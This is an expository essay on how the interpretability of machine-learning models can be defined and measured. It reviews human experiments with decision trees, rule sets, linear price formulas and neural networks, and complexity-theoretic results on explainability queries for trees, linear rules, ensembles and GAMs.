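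A definition based on what people can do with a model must also describe those people carefully. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (a different work from the 2018 one), Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people how to find a faulty part in a circuit. The best strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to halving the number of possible faults. Among 144 participants, neither explanations written by language models nor short ones written by experts had a significant effect overall, on circuits or on two related kinds of problem. But among the 56 people who had done well on the first problem, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who learned without any. This second analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, an average over everyone can hide an explanation's benefit to some people.

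A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows a model's score until people have tried using it. This doesn't refute the definition, since a model can have a score before anyone measures it, just as a mineral has a hardness before anyone scratches it. But an algorithm that compares thousands of trees can't run an experiment with people on each one. Muggleton and colleagues hoped to use the time people spent on a program to estimate how well they understood it. People who took longer tended to score lower, but the correlation was only −0.38, so time accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores (0.38² ≈ 0.14). Measuring the time also requires people to try the program.

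Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest building a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and people's performance in the cells. Statistical methods could then predict the empty cells, much as online shops predict which products a customer will like. They admit that filling each cell would be expensive.

Replacing people with language models would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations they are supposed to rely on. Their ratings of explanations aren't reliable either. In the circuit study, language models rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-made templates of earlier studies, but people learned no more from the machine-written explanations than from practice alone.

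### Is success the same as understanding?

Once a researcher has fixed all the conditions and ruled out guessing, Carnap's method permits defining understanding a model as scoring well on the test, because the person who gives an explication may choose its rules. But researchers don't treat their own scores this way. In the fruit experiment, Ai and colleagues gave half credit for any answer that sorted the fruit perfectly but from heaviest to lightest instead of lightest to heaviest, since the person had evidently managed to sort and had only forgotten the direction. That adjustment, like correcting a score for guessing, makes sense only if the score is evidence of something else.

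People can also get similar scores by thinking in different ways. The researchers compared each participant's weighings with those of standard sorting algorithms. In one group, people whose weighings resembled merge sort, which repeatedly combines ordered rows, averaged 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who used other strategies averaged 0.83, and the difference wasn't significant, so the score alone would not show who had picked up the idea of merging.

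In the island game, students who had seen the explanations described their strategy for 19 of their moves on three-move problems. None of the descriptions was good by the researchers' criteria, yet 14 of the 19 moves were correct. These students may have understood something they couldn't put into words, or they may have played well without understanding the rule. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) paraphrases Michie's ultra-strong criterion in a way that separates these possibilities, since it requires the user to understand the hypotheses and their consequences and to perform better as a result.

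For Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions correctly, so it isn't something hidden behind everything a person can do. But a test can include only some of those questions. A tenant who works out 20 rents has answered only one kind of question, and might still be unable to say how much extra area makes up for another kilometre, or which flats get a negative rent. If interpretability is this broader ability, a test score reflects only a sample of it. The score is good evidence when the questions cover what the agent needs to do with the model.

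## What have experiments with people found?

Researchers have asked people to do several tasks with simple models, such as working out an output, following a recommendation or noticing a mistake. The same model can help people with one task and hinder them with another.

### Working through a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether trees and linear models are easier to use than neural networks. They gave each of 1,000 people recruited online one model of each kind, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried. The linear model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability and predicts yes if the probability is at least 0.5. The neural network was small. The data were artificial and the inputs were named with letters,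 so nobody could use outside knowledge.

Each person first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one case. Then, with no space to repeat the calculation, they said what the answer would be after a small change to one input. Half the correct answers were yes, and half the changes switched the answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on each task.

| Model | Worked out the answer | Answered the what-if question | Got both right |
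|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did better with the decision tree than with the logistic regression or the neural network. They did significantly better with the logistic regression than with the network on the what-if question, but not when working out the original answer.

Guessing could account for part of these scores. If everyone either knew the answer or tossed a coin, 54% of participants could run the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. (If a share s know the answer, the score is s + (1 − s)/2, so s is twice the score minus 1.) This estimate is rough, since people also make arithmetic mistakes.

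Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable if people can do both tasks, and they take a score significantly above 50% as evidence that people can. The tree and the logistic regression pass, and the network fails on the what-if question. But whether a score is significant depends on the number of participants. With about twice as many, the network's 54% would have passed, even after the researchers' correction for running many tests. A definition needs a minimum score that doesn't depend on the number of participants.

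The presentation may also have favoured the tree. People saw the tree as a diagram, but for the other two models they filled in a worksheet, one multiplication at a time. At the end they had to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)) and check whether it was above 0.5. It is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above 0, so they could have just checked the total. A better worksheet might have narrowed the gap.

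The researchers also counted the operations a computer performs when it runs each model on one case. In their example tree, the count is three per question plus two, so reaching an output takes 17 operations after five questions and 32 after ten. People took longer when there were more operations, and some needed over half an hour for a neural network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The networks always needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so it's hard to tell whether people struggled with networks because of the number of operations or something else about them.

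### What slows people down

Two predictions from the same tree can have different operation counts. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) found that this difference matters a good deal to readers. They tested 69 data-mining experts, computer science students and other IT specialists in Slovenia and Croatia, 52 of whom answered all 98 questions. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as birds and fish.

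How long people took depended most on what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, which is how far down the tree someone has to go to answer the question. In the rent tree, a question about a small flat has a depth of 1 and one about a large flat has a depth of 2. When people classified animals, greater question depth significantly increased their time in 13 of 18 comparisons. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but mainly on questions that weren't trivial.

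When people rated whole trees, however, the number of leaves mattered most. Across 11 trees, the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with the tree's depth. This fits Lipton's distinction between the size of a whole tree and the work needed for one prediction. Someone who classifies one animal follows a single path, while someone who rates a tree looks at all of it, so the right measure seems to depend on the task.

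Piltaver and colleagues propose a measure that adds up the depths of all the leaves, each multiplied by a weight. If each weight is the share of cases that end in that leaf, the measure is the average number of questions per case. For the rent tree, this is 1.2 if 80% of flats are small (0.8·1 + 0.2·2) and 1.8 if only 20% are, so the measure reflects which cases users will mostly ask about. But with equal weights, its correlation with the ratings was only 0.74, so counting leaves predicted people's opinions better.

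Some tasks were much harder than others. People classified 98% of animals correctly and were right 96% of the time when they checked whether a tree agreed with a statement. They were right 88% of the time when they said which features would have to change to put an animal in another class, and 73% of the time when they looked for an unusual property in a tree, such as a bird's inability to fly. Experts and students did equally well at checking statements, but on the discovery task experts scored 89% and students 64%.

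Presentation mattered even when the function stayed the same. Participants compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible. On average, they preferred a coloured diagram to plain text by 2.3 and meaningful labels to meaningless ones by 1.5. They preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.9. These ratings are opinions, but tests of performance also showed that negative wording, such as "not aquatic" instead of "aquatic", made people slower and less accurate. This effect was larger than that of adding leaves or depth.

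The most detailed results for rule sets come from Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, again to stop people from relying on what they already knew. Participants had to choose a suitable food or drug, check a recommendation, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed data from only the 367 who did well enough on practice questions and didn't take very long breaks.

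The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often a condition recurred, and the number of intermediate concepts. For example, a rule set for flats might define "well equipped" as having a balcony and a lift and then use that name, or it can repeat "balcony and lift" wherever it is needed. The table gives the change in response time for people who answered correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medical questions | Food questions |
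|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more repetition of a condition | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |

Going from two lines to ten added about 9 seconds, while going from one concept to five added about 24. Concepts had significant effects in both domains, length in only one, and repetition in neither. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study by the same group, also found that extra lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repetition.

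The last row of the table is surprising, since a named concept makes each rule shorter. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Muggleton and colleagues had also found little benefit from an invented relation that shortened a program. A measure that counts only the total length of the rules would miss this difficulty.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the difficulty affected response times instead. What-if questions did reduce accuracy compared with choosing a food or drug, and took about 9 to 21 seconds longer.

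### Tables, trees and rules

A decision table arranges the conditions in a grid so that exactly one column applies to each case. The rent tree would look like this:

| | Small flat | Large, near flat | Large, distant flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area (m²) | at most 50 | over 50 | over 50 |
| Distance (km) | any | at most 5 | over 5 |
| Rent | 800 | 1,250 | 1,000 |

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions use weighted sums of inputs. Business students with no experience of any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, and voted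 them the easiest to use.

Other researchers have found the opposite preference. *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness* describes an experiment with a decision-support program that could display its knowledge as rule tables, trees, three-dimensional graphs or regression weights. Participants rated trees as clearly more comprehensible than the other displays. Lage and colleagues also cite a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables for games. The experiments differ in their participants, subject matter and measures, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the disagreement. But the disagreement is a reason not to treat "tables are more interpretable than trees" as a general law.

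### Predicting the output of a price formula

The experiments so far compared different kinds of model or different amounts of complexity. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) instead showed people models with the same outputs and varied what they could see. In four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, participants estimated the sale prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. Its simplest version was

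price = 350,000·bathrooms + 1,000·area − 260,000

with the price in dollars and the area in square feet. A flat with one bathroom and 925 square feet gets 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = 1,015,000.

A second version kept these weights and added six inputs, such as the number of rooms and the distance to the subway. The researchers chose ordinary flats for which both versions gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest 100,000 dollars. Each participant saw either the two-input or the eight-input model, either with its weights shown or as a black box. Everyone could see all eight facts about each flat, whether or not the model used them.

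In the first experiment, 1,250 people began with ten practice flats, seeing the model's prediction and then the actual price for each. For each of twelve new flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. One group estimated the prices without a model. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused the first participants.

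People who saw the two-input formula guessed its output significantly more accurately than the other groups in both experiments. We calculate from the reported test statistics that this difference accounts for about 13% of the relevant variation in people's average errors in the first experiment and 15% in the second. This effect is substantial, but many people still made large errors, even though the formula requires only one multiplication, one addition and one subtraction for a one-bathroom flat.

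Showing the weights helped people predict the output of the two-input model, but it made their predictions worse when the model had eight inputs. People who saw the eight-input formula made the worst guesses of any group. They had more information than people who saw no weights but apparently couldn't use it in the time they were willing to spend. This is a problem for any definition on which revealing a model's workings always makes it more interpretable. It also shows why the effects of size and visibility can't be measured separately.

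A small preliminary study also found an effect on people's own judgments. Participants made an estimate for each flat before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-input formula on earlier flats made estimates closer to the prediction. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the weights and begun to use them. Someone who learns a formula well may therefore become a less independent check on it.

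### Following the model's advice

The researchers expected people to rely more on a small, visible formula than on a black box with eight inputs. They measured reliance by how far a person's final estimate was from the model's prediction. On ordinary flats, they found no significant difference between the two groups in either experiment (p = 0.50 and p = 0.63).

Final estimates can be close to a prediction for two reasons, though. A person may have changed their mind or may have agreed with the model from the start. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants therefore estimated all the prices before they learned anything about the model, and could revise their estimates afterwards. The researchers then calculated

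weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. A person who first says 1,000,000, sees a prediction of 1,400,000 and ends at 1,200,000 has a weight of 0.5. Again the small visible formula and the large black box didn't differ significantly (p = 0.21).

On ordinary flats, people with any version of the model were more accurate than those without one, but less accurate on average than the model itself, so they would have done better by relying on it more. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were more confident in it than people with the large black box were in theirs, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely. The difference in confidence wasn't significant in the second experiment.

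A person can understand a model perfectly and still disregard its advice, perhaps because they notice that it leaves out the number of bedrooms, so we shouldn't conclude that the formula failed as an interpretable model. Whether people follow a model's advice shows whether they rely on it, which is reasonable to want from a decision aid. It is evidence of understanding only if understanding the model would give people a reason to follow it.

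### Noticing the model's mistakes

The formula adds 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, however few bedrooms a flat has, so it badly mispredicts the prices of unusual flats. One flat in the test had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The formula predicted a price of 1,190,000 dollars, but the flat had sold for 649,000. The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula predicted 1,516,000 dollars.

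For the invented flat, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's overly high prediction than people with a black box, in both the first experiment (p = 0.003) and the second (p < 0.001). For the real flat, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's, but those who saw the weights gave estimates further from the actual price. People without any model estimated this flat's price more accurately than people with one.

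The researchers offered two explanations. The weights may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who had just predicted the model's output correctly may also have started their own estimate from that figure. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer put them at a disadvantage.

A fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the first explanation. The researchers no longer asked participants to guess the model's output, which removed that starting point. They used only the two-input model and two invented flats, the second of which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

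| Flat | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | weights made people worse (p < 0.001) | no significant difference (p = 0.996) |
| 350 square feet | weights made people worse (p < 0.001) | no significant difference (p = 0.10) |

A reminder to look at the flat removed most of the harm, which supports the idea that the weights distracted people. The effect was also fairly small. By the same calculation as before, seeing the weights accounted for about 1% of the variation between people in the first experiment and 3% in the second and fourth. These figures may understate the effect compared with the 13% and 15% for predicting outputs, because each comes from a single flat instead of an average over ten.

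Compared with a black box, a visible formula can make errors easier to find for an expert who inspects the whole model and harder to find for a layperson who checks one prediction at a time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the formula to design their unusual flats. They saw the large weight on bathrooms and worked out where it would lead to absurd prices, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Their participants looked at one flat after another and were not told to search for weaknesses. The tenant and the statistician differed in the same way over negative rents.

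### Do people find shorter rules more plausible?

Judging whether a rule is plausible depends on what someone believes about the world, just as noticing an absurd price for a flat requires knowing something about flats. Shorter rules may not seem more plausible. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) distinguish how accurately people can apply a model from how likely they are to accept it. For example, people could easily apply a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, but nobody would believe it.

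The researchers generated 158 pairs of rules about poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities and film ratings. Most pairs had a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. For mushrooms, a short rule might mention only a foul smell, while a long one might list the colour of the veil, the spacing of the gills and several other features. Participants said which rule in a pair was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it, on a scale from −2 to 2. Across five related experiments on plausibility, not all of them about length, 390 people in the US, Britain and Canada gave 2,958 judgments.

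People showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four domains they weakly preferred longer ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect this with known biases, including the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of facts to be more probable than one of those facts alone. Extra conditions can make a rule sound better informed without making it more reliable.

This result is consistent with the finding that extra rules and conditions slow people down, because these participants never had to apply the rules. But it does count against using acceptance as a test of interpretability. By that test, adding irrelevant conditions to a rule could make it more interpretable. Acceptance still matters to developers who want doctors to use a model, but they should measure it separately.

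### Which findings hold up?

The best-supported finding is that people take longer when they have more to work through. Piltaver and colleagues, Slack and colleagues, and Lage and colleagues all found this, using trees, worksheets and rule sets, and participants ranging from online workers to data-mining experts. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues also found that people were slower and made more mistakes with larger models. The other evidence on mistakes is mixed. In the experiment on operation counts, people were less accurate on trees that required more work, but accuracy hardly fell for the small trees about animals or the rules about aliens.

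A definition based only on accuracy would therefore miss much of what makes models hard to use. People classified nearly all the animals correctly with trees of every size, so an accuracy test with the tree in view would hardly distinguish a tree with 3 leaves from one with 11. Researchers could include time in the score, but they would have to decide how many seconds are worth one mistake. They could instead set a time limit based on the real task. A clerk with a queue of applicants may have thirty seconds per case, while an auditor may have a week for the whole model.

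The evidence for ranking trees above linear models is much weaker. It comes from one experiment, with two tasks and one way of presenting each model. Neither task involved trade-offs, such as how much extra area makes up for another kilometre. Linear models suit questions about trade-offs, so a test made up of them might well reverse the ranking. None of these experiments included a GAM, so they don't show whether people read its curves more easily than a list of weights or a tree.

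The results for the price formula have been replicated in new samples, but the same team ran all four experiments, with one kind of model and much the same flats. The advantage in predicting outputs appeared both times they tested it, and the lack of a difference in following advice appeared all three times. The disadvantage in noticing mistakes appeared in three of the four experiments. In the other, people gave their own estimates first, which was enough to remove the disadvantage, so a definition has to include the order of the questions in its test conditions.

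Less is known about whether rankings hold across populations. Experts did better than students on most tasks with trees, but the two groups might still rank the trees the same way. Even people with similar training may disagree. When Piltaver and colleagues asked whether a tree with two branches at each split was easier to understand than a shallower one with three, 42% of participants saw little or no difference, and the rest divided about equally between the two. To test whether a ranking depends on the population, researchers would have to give different groups the same models and task, then compare how the models rank within each group.

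## Can interpretability be defined by the cost of answering questions about a model?

Experiments with people are slow, and their results depend on who takes part and how the page looks. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose a way to compare models without participants. They choose a question someone might ask about a model's output, which they call an explainability query, and work out how many steps a computer needs to answer it as the model gets larger. If the number of steps grows much faster for one class of models than for another, they call the first class less interpretable with respect to that query.

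The theory covers only classifiers whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. It therefore excludes a model that predicts rents in euros, but it is well suited to a rule that decides which flats qualify for something.

### Three queries about one rule

Suppose a city certifies a flat (output 1) if

2·x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2

where x₁ is 1 if the flat has a lift, x₂ is 1 if it has a balcony, x₃ is 1 if it has a cellar, and each is 0 otherwise. Take a flat with a lift and a cellar but no balcony, which is the input (1, 0, 1). Its total is 3, so it passes.

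The **minimum change required** is the smallest number of input flips that changes the output. Here it is one, because removing the lift reduces the total to 1. Removing the cellar instead would leave a total of 2, which is still enough.

A sufficient reason is a set of the flat's actual values that settles the output whatever the other inputs are, and the **minimum sufficient reason** is the smallest such set. The lift alone is sufficient because it already contributes 2, but the cellar alone is not, since a flat with only a cellar gets 1.

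**Counting completions** means fixing some inputs and counting how many ways of filling in the rest give output 1. If nothing is fixed, 5 of the 8 possible flats pass, namely the four with a lift and the one with a balcony and a cellar but no lift. If we fix only that the flat has a cellar, 3 of the 4 completions pass. If all completions are equally likely, a flat with a cellar therefore has a 75% chance of a certificate.

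With three inputs, anyone can answer these questions by listing all eight cases. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ cases, and for n = 60 a computer that checks a billion cases per second would need about 36 years. For large n, answering the questions is practical only if some algorithm can avoid checking every case.

### P, NP and #P

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the computation needed to solve them grows with the size of the input in the worst case. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", even if finding the proof is slow. For example, checking that a given change to three inputs flips a network's output is easy, but finding such a change may be hard. The NP-complete problems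 are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, which would mean P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are rather than whether there is one. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since anyone who knows the number of solutions knows whether it is zero.

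Barceló and colleagues define their central notion as follows. A class of models C₁ is strictly more c-interpretable than a class C₂ with respect to a query if

- the query for models in C₁ belongs to a complexity class K₁,
- the query for models in C₂ is at least as hard as every problem in K₂, and
- K₁ is strictly contained in K₂.

They apply this to three classes of models. Perceptrons are linear rules with a threshold, like the one for certificates. Free binary decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, with no input tested twice on the same path. The third class is a standard kind of neural network that turns negative values into 0 between layers.

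| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear rules | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a given sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

(A coNP problem is one where "no" has a quickly checkable proof, in this case a single completion with a different output. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a computer that got the answers to all NP problems for free.)

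If the usual conjectures hold, every query is easier to answer for diagrams than for networks, and every query except counting is easier for linear rules than for networks. This matches what most people say about these models. Whether a query is easier for linear rules or for diagrams depends on the query.

### Why linear rules and trees have different strengths

In a linear rule, each input changes the total by a fixed amount, whatever the other inputs are. For the flat (1, 0, 1), the lift adds 2, the cellar adds 1, and the missing balcony adds nothing, though having one could only raise the total. To find the smallest change, an algorithm sorts the inputs by how much flipping them would lower the total, then flips them in that order until the output changes. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it fixes inputs one at a time, in the same order, until the total is high enough to give the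 same output even if all the others take their worst values. Sorting is fast, so both queries are in P, but both algorithms depend on additivity.

In a decision tree, how much an input matters depends on which others are fixed. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) describes a sufficient reason as a set of input values that blocks every path to the opposite output. In one example, all four inputs are 1 and three paths lead to the other output. Either x₁ or x₂ blocks the first path, either x₁ or x₄ blocks the second, and only x₃ blocks the third. Keeping x₁ and x₃ is therefore enough, but if x₁ is discarded first, x₂, x₃ and x₄ must all be kept. An algorithm can quickly find a reason from which nothing can be dropped, but finding the smallest one may require comparing a huge number of combinations.

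Counting is easier with the tree. A tree for the certificate rule first checks for a lift and outputs 1 if there is one. Otherwise it checks for a balcony and, if there is one, for a cellar. The leaf for flats with a lift covers four of the eight inputs, and the leaf for flats with a balcony and a cellar but no lift covers one. Since no input reaches two leaves, the algorithm just adds 4 and 1.

A linear rule has no such ready-made groups. Counting the flats that pass is a version of the knapsack problem, where one counts the selections of items whose total weight stays within a limit. If the weights are small whole numbers, a shortcut is to record how many flats have each total, then add up the counts for the totals that pass. For the certificate rule, the totals 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 occur 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 times, and totals of 2 or more pass, so the count is 5. The shortcut stops working when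 the weights have many digits, because nearly every flat may then have its own total. Barceló and colleagues show that an algorithm can still approximate the count efficiently for linear rules but, under standard assumptions, not for neural networks, where exact counting remains hard even with small weights. Counting is therefore easier for linear rules than for networks, but the table is too coarse to show this.

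This classification is also too coarse to separate shallow networks from deep ones, since the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification and assume a further conjecture to prove that networks with 6 layers are strictly more c-interpretable than networks with 36 layers for the minimum-change query. Their result applies to networks whose weights have a limited number of digits.

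### Harder questions about trees

Trees do worse on other queries. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduces a logical language in which people can write their own queries. One query concerns stable inputs, those for which no single flip changes the output. In the certificate rule, the only stable flat that passes is the one with a lift, a balcony and a cellar. A surveyor who knows that a flat has no cellar can conclude that its certificate, if it gets one, would be lost if one particular feature changed. Arenas and colleagues prove that deciding whether a partly described input can be completed to a stable one with output 1 is NP-hard for decision trees. They also identify a family of queries that are all easy for linear rules, though some are NP-hard for trees.

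They tested a prototype with 60 random queries on trees with up to 1,000 leaves, and no query took more than 2.5 seconds on a modest computer. But the prototype handles only a restricted part of the language, for which they have a fast algorithm, so the test doesn't show that the hard queries are quick in practice.

Sufficient reasons are also often too long to be useful, so researchers study probabilistic reasons, which settle the output with probability at least δ instead of with certainty. In the certificate rule, the cellar is a reason for passing with δ = 0.75. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that deciding whether a tree has a probabilistic reason of a given size is NP-hard. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much. According to *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023), it is NP-hard even to distinguish cases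 with a very small and very good reason from cases where every moderately good reason includes almost all the inputs.

The problem is hard partly because extra information can make a probabilistic reason worse. A flat with a cellar passes with probability 75%, but if it also has no balcony, the probability falls to 50%, because it then passes only if it has a lift. An algorithm can't simply drop values one at a time and stop when the probability gets too low, because dropping another value might raise it again.

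Surprisingly, the problem gets easier if one asks about all flats at once. If two random flats both have a lift or both lack one, the certificate rule gives them the same output with probability 81%. That falls to 56% if they match on the cellar instead, and to 53% if they needn't match on anything. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that fixing another input never lowers this average probability. An algorithm can therefore drop inputs one at a time, and for trees with independent inputs it takes polynomial time to find a set that can't be reduced further.

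*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) gives an algorithm that works for any classifier with discrete, independent inputs and only needs to run the classifier on examples of its choice. If we limit the number of inputs in the answer, the number of values each input can take and the precision, the running time grows polynomially with the total number of inputs, and the answer is very probably close to the best possible. So if we defined interpretability by this query alone, the contrast between neural networks and simple models would largely disappear.

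### Conditions that a path doesn't need

The path to a leaf, which many people count as the explanation of a tree's output, can include conditions that aren't needed for that output. In the certificate tree, the path for one kind of flat is "no lift, a balcony and a cellar". The balcony and the cellar are enough for the flat to pass, but a tenant who reads the path might think that the flat passed partly because it has no lift.

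In the rent tree, testing area first removes an unnecessary test of distance, but for some functions, reordering the tests can't remove all redundancy. Suppose a flat passes if it has a lift or a balcony. If the tree tests for a lift first, one path is "no lift, a balcony", where "no lift" is redundant because a balcony is enough to pass. Testing for a balcony first gives the path "no balcony, a lift", where "no balcony" is redundant for the same reason.

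Redundancy can also grow without limit. Izza and colleagues consider a rule that groups its inputs into pairs and returns 1 if both inputs in at least one pair are 1. With 20 inputs, a tree can have a path with 20 conditions even though the two conditions on the last pair are enough to determine the output. No node in this tree is superfluous, so pruning can't remove the redundancy without making the tree less accurate.

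Izza and colleagues measured how common this is by training trees on 80 public datasets with two standard tools. On average, 32% of the paths from one tool and 47% from the other contained redundant conditions. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* also found redundant conditions in trees from programs that search for the best sparse tree. In one of these trees, a path tested five inputs although two were enough. The paper also proves that only a very restricted kind of function has a tree without redundancy.

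Izza and colleagues conclude that some trees can hardly be called interpretable, which follows if interpretability means that the paths are short explanations. But their algorithm shortens a path in polynomial time, and it took well under a second on average to process a whole tree. By the standard of c-interpretability, that counts in favour of trees. The conclusions differ because the first assumes that the agent is a tenant with only the diagram, who gets the long explanation, and the second assumes a tenant with the program, who gets the short one.

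A redundant condition also does no harm to someone who only wants to work out the output. They reach the right leaf regardless.

### Ensembles

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* gives some mathematical support to the common view that random forests are black boxes. All four queries in the table above belong to the same complexity classes for ensembles of trees and ensembles of linear rules as they do for neural networks. Making the individual models very small doesn't help if there are enough of them.

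Limiting the number of models helps with trees but not with linear rules. Suppose one linear rule requires the total of certain amounts to be at least 100, another requires it to be at most 100, and a flat passes only if it satisfies both. Checking whether any flat can pass then means checking whether some selection of the amounts adds up to exactly 100. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and the proof that two linear rules are enough to make queries hard relies on it.

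With trees, an algorithm can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which is manageable, but ten such trees have 10²⁰. Most of the queries are therefore in P when the number of trees is fixed. The exception is finding a minimum sufficient reason, which is already hard for one tree.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* recommends using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. This is sensible for someone who wants a computer to generate explanations, but it may be bad advice for someone who wants to read the model. The eleven-item vote, for instance, is far easier to read as a forest of one-question trees than as a single tree. That forest is also easy for a computer to explain on most queries because it is a linear rule, which shows that results about a whole class of models needn't hold for every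 member.

### GAMs

Some queries about a GAM are hard to answer, even though it is a sum of curves with one input each. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show in *Additive Models Explained* that the difficulty depends on the query, the kind of curve and the values the inputs can take. The curves may be splines (smooth curves pieced together from simple polynomials), small neural networks or sums of many trees. In the table, "easy" means answerable in polynomial time, and "hard" means at least as hard as NP-complete or coNP-complete problems.

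| Inputs | Curves | Minimum change and sufficient reasons | Shapley values, numerical output | Finding redundant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few listed values | any | easy | easy | hard |
| Large discrete range | splines | easy | easy | hard |
| Large discrete range | networks or sums of trees | hard | hard | hard |
| Continuous | splines | easy | easy | easy |
| Continuous | networks or sums of trees | hard | hard | hard |

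An algorithm can answer the minimum change and sufficient reasons questions as it does for linear rules, if it can find the highest and lowest points of each curve. If an input has only a few possible values, the algorithm can try them all. For splines, it can calculate the extremes. A curve from a deep network can have so many bends that finding its highest point is a hard problem.

Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, can become much harder to compute when a threshold is added to a linear formula. In the rent formula, suppose the average flat has 70 square metres and is 5 km from the centre, so that the average prediction is 1,040. If area and distance are independent, then for a flat of 80 square metres at 3 km, area contributes 12·10 = 120 and distance contributes 20·2 = 40, and 1,040 + 120 + 40 = 1,200. Computing each share requires only that input's weight, value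 and average. If the output is instead whether the flat qualifies for a subsidy, the effect of area depends on how close the other inputs bring the flat to the cut-off. Computing the shares then requires considering combinations of inputs, and becomes as hard as the problems in #P.

Thresholds also explain why redundant inputs are hard to find. In the rule

10·x₁ + 10·x₂ + x₃ ≥ 10

x₃ has a weight but never affects the output. To discover this in general, one has to rule out every combination of the other inputs that falls just short of the threshold. Bassan and colleagues show that with continuous inputs, it is enough to check whether the input's own curve is zero everywhere, which is easy for splines.

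Counting completions is hard in all five rows. In the first row, it becomes easy if the coefficients have few digits, as it does for linear rules. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest rounding the coefficients and dividing continuous inputs into a few intervals.

These distinctions matter to a programmer, but many of them would be invisible to a reader. Someone who looks at a plotted curve can usually see roughly where its highest point is, whether a spline or a network produced it. (A plot can miss a very narrow spike, which is the sort of case that makes the problem hard in theory.)

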